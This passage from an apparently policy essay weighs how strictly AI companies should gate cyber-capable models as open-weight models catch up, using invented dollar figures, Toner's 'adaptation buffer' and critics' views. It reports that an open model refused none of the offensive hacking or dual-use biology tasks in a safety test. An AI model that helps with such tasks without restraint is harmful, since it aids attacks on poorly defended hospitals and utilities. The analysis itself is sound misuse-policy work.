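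AISI gives the network result less weight because it used only a few networks and nobody was defending them. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, four months earlier, in hacking ability.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate, of 5.7 months, from the firm Lyptus Research. The estimates all put the gap at less than a year, but they use different models and tests, so they don't show whether it is now growing or shrinking. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Alex Stamos predicted "something like six months", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

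An average lag can be wrong for a particular model. AISI warned that its result did not show how soon open models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says that GLM-5.3 has already reached the Mythos level. Lee and Barry's estimate seems to place GLM-5.3 slightly lower, at about the level of the best closed models just before Mythos.

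Open models also come with weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The article puts the model only a few months behind the frontier in biology too, so biology checks on general models may also be useful for only a limited time. But a biological attacker still needs a laboratory, and controls on materials and synthetic DNA remain useful after the model is public.

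### What happens to the comparison over time

Suppose each misuser of the cyber tool would do $2 million of harm. Each month, the stricter check now prevents $2 million of harm and loses $1 million of legitimate value. If an equally capable open model appears after six months, the check's net gain by then is $6 million.

After that, most attackers can switch, so suppose the harm prevented falls by 90%, to $200,000 a month. Only some defenders can switch, so suppose the value lost falls by just half, to $500,000 a month. The check now loses $300,000 a month, and after another 20 months these losses cancel the earlier $6 million gain.

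This result depends on attackers switching more easily than defenders. This is plausible because a criminal can download any model, while a hospital may lack the hardware or staff to run one, or may have rules against Chinese software. If defenders could switch just as easily, the value lost would also fall by 90%, to $100,000 a month. The check would still be worth keeping, though much less would be at stake.

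Some companies are preparing to switch AI models if they lose access to one. After the government order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, a security executive told IT Brew that more clients were planning for disruptions. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* suggests mixing the newest closed models with older and open-weight ones. This would make a strict check less disruptive for such companies, but firms that can maintain several AI systems are probably not the poorly defended ones.

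A company therefore needs to review each restriction as open models improve. Moving the strictest check to the newest model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, makes sense if open models are nearly as capable as the older one. A single permanent rule for all hacking tools would keep defenders from using abilities that attackers already have.

### The adaptation buffer

If a check works only for a few months, its value depends partly on what people do in that time. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an adaptation buffer, meaning the time between when a leading model first has a dangerous ability and when anyone who wants that ability can get it.

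Toner argues that each new leading model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. Restricting the newest models is feasible because few organisations can build them. Keeping a fixed ability, such as hacking a power grid, away from criminals forever would mean controlling ever cheaper and more common computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the leading models within a year.

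*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise expects restrictions on models to become less feasible and less effective, and compares the choice to climate policy. Cutting emissions limits climate change, but people also have to adapt to the change that still happens. For AI misuse, adaptation could mean better security at power companies, or stocks of protective equipment and faster detection of outbreaks.

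Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. A company can delay the wide release of a dangerous ability, as an access tier does. Researchers can also forecast the ability earlier, so preparation starts before the first model has it. Toner admits the buffer may still be too short, particularly if several new dangers arrive at once or operators of critical systems are slow to change.

The buffer argument supports having a gate, but not necessarily a very strict one. A flaw that a defender fixes this month stays fixed after open models catch up, so v is highest early on. Losing a legitimate user for the first six months can therefore do more damage than losing the same user for the next six, which makes a long review especially wasteful early on.

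Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) quotes Amy Robertson of the defence contractor MITRE, who thought the government's 30-day review of new models might be long enough to find some of the worst problems but not to build a defence against them.

A published fix does not protect people until they install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Organisations that install updates late are exposed for longer, so giving software makers a head start helps these organisations only if the fixes reach them in time.

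It is hard to say how much the first buffer achieved. Lambert wrote in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little sign of serious new harm, and that an open Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". A wave of critical flaws then became public in what people called Black October. Lambert still mostly holds that view, but with more doubt, and now thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

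If an open model of this strength does limited damage, h may have been smaller in April than many people feared, which would weaken the case for keeping Mythos from so many defenders. Or defenders may have used the intervening months to repair the worst flaws, which would support the restriction. The events of October are consistent with both explanations.

### A small circle first

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair it before attackers had similar models. Nearly all legitimate users got no access, but the total value can still be high if those organisations protect many others. In the invented example, the looser check admits 9,600 cyber users, who produce $48 million of value. Fifty partners would match that if each produced $960,000, which is plausible for a company whose software runs on 100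 million people's devices.

Some of those left out accepted the arrangement. The programmer Simon Willison found the risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). Health-ISAC, a network through which healthcare organisations share security warnings, worried about widening access too soon. It gave the example of Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing defences that criminals have misused since 2012, where an effort to curb the misuse made real progress only in 2023 (TechTarget, *Health-ISAC*).

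That comparison somewhat overstates the risk, because customers run Cobalt Strike on their own computers, whereas Anthropic can cut off access to a model on its servers. But limiting access to a small group doesn't guarantee security. Health-ISAC also noted claims that unauthorised parties had already gained access to Mythos.

The case for limiting access to a small group weakens with time. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and its later changes fit that forecast. If a product that returns only a patch or an alert cut h for the hypothetical cyber tool from $500,000 to $50,000, the stricter check would prevent only $600,000 of harm and still cost $12 million, so an easy check would be better.

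### Wide access through automated checks

OpenAI argued for wide access on the grounds that risk depends on the user and the evidence that they can be trusted, as well as on the model, so better automated verification should let in more people.

With the invented figures, this is the right policy as long as each misuser would do less than $1 million of harm. Above that, the harm from the 12 extra misusers outweighs the benefit from the 2,400 extra defenders. The policy also assumes that an automated check can tell the two groups apart, which an ID check alone cannot do.

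OpenAI accepts part of this objection, since at first it offered its most permissive model only to vetted users. So the two companies disagreed less about the most dangerous tools than their announcements suggested. They differed most clearly on how quickly ordinary defenders should get something useful. Since October, both have offered individuals a lower tier of access.

### Promoting access to weak defenders

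Ee and Kraprayoon object that neither company had a concrete plan for using access to improve defence. They worry most about hospitals, utilities and ports, which often hold sensitive data but spend too little on security. Until now, many of these organisations have been fairly safe because there were too few skilled attackers to bother with them. If AI makes attacks easy, they will lose that protection, and defending them will matter more.

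The proposal to help poorly defended users, unlike a looser check, need not let in more misusers. Suppose that help costs $10,000 for each of the 2,400 such users in the example, or $24 million in all. If it raises the share who benefit from 10% to 60%, it adds $38.4 million of value, which is more than it costs. If the share rises only to 30%, the gain is $15.4 million and the programme loses money. The evidence on coaching for water utilities is too weak to show which is more likely.

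Ee and Kraprayoon extend their lockdown comparison to China. Strict controls kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but the vaccines were less effective than the Western mRNA ones, too few elderly people took them, and many people died when the controls ended. The comparison fits organisations that do nothing during the buffer, though unlike a population leaving lockdown, they don't all face the same attack at once.

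### Haves and have-nots

Other critics object to private companies deciding who can defend themselves. Vaibhav Garg, who leads cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that a private process might leave out organisations essential to critical infrastructure. He wants a public and transparent procedure for widening access. He also pointed out that many organisations lack the means to run a model, confirm its findings and install the fixes, so access alone would not put them on an equal footing.

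The comparison at the start of this section counts a dollar saved by a bank the same as a dollar saved by a rural clinic, so it can miss what these critics care about. Anyone who thinks the clinic's losses matter more should give them more weight, which makes a strict check harder to justify. The comparison can also overstate the benefit of helping only strong organisations. If a bank's better defences lead attackers to target the clinic instead, the clinic's added losses offset part of the bank's gain.

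Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle. Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a leading model, so governments should concentrate on improving security. This is convincing for everyday crime, where attackers already have good substitutes. It does not settle whether to restrict the newest models, since a six-month lead still gives defenders time to repair software that millions of people use.

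How strict a check is also depends on who runs it. A company may face lawsuits and bad publicity if a customer it approved attacks a hospital, but it is unlikely to be blamed if a hospital it turned away suffers an attack that access might have prevented. This gives the company a reason to be too strict, much as pharmacies had a reason to turn away buprenorphine patients. The income from each extra customer gives it a reason to be more lenient. A public body would have its own biases, but it could be required to publish its estimates of h and v so that outsiders could challenge them.
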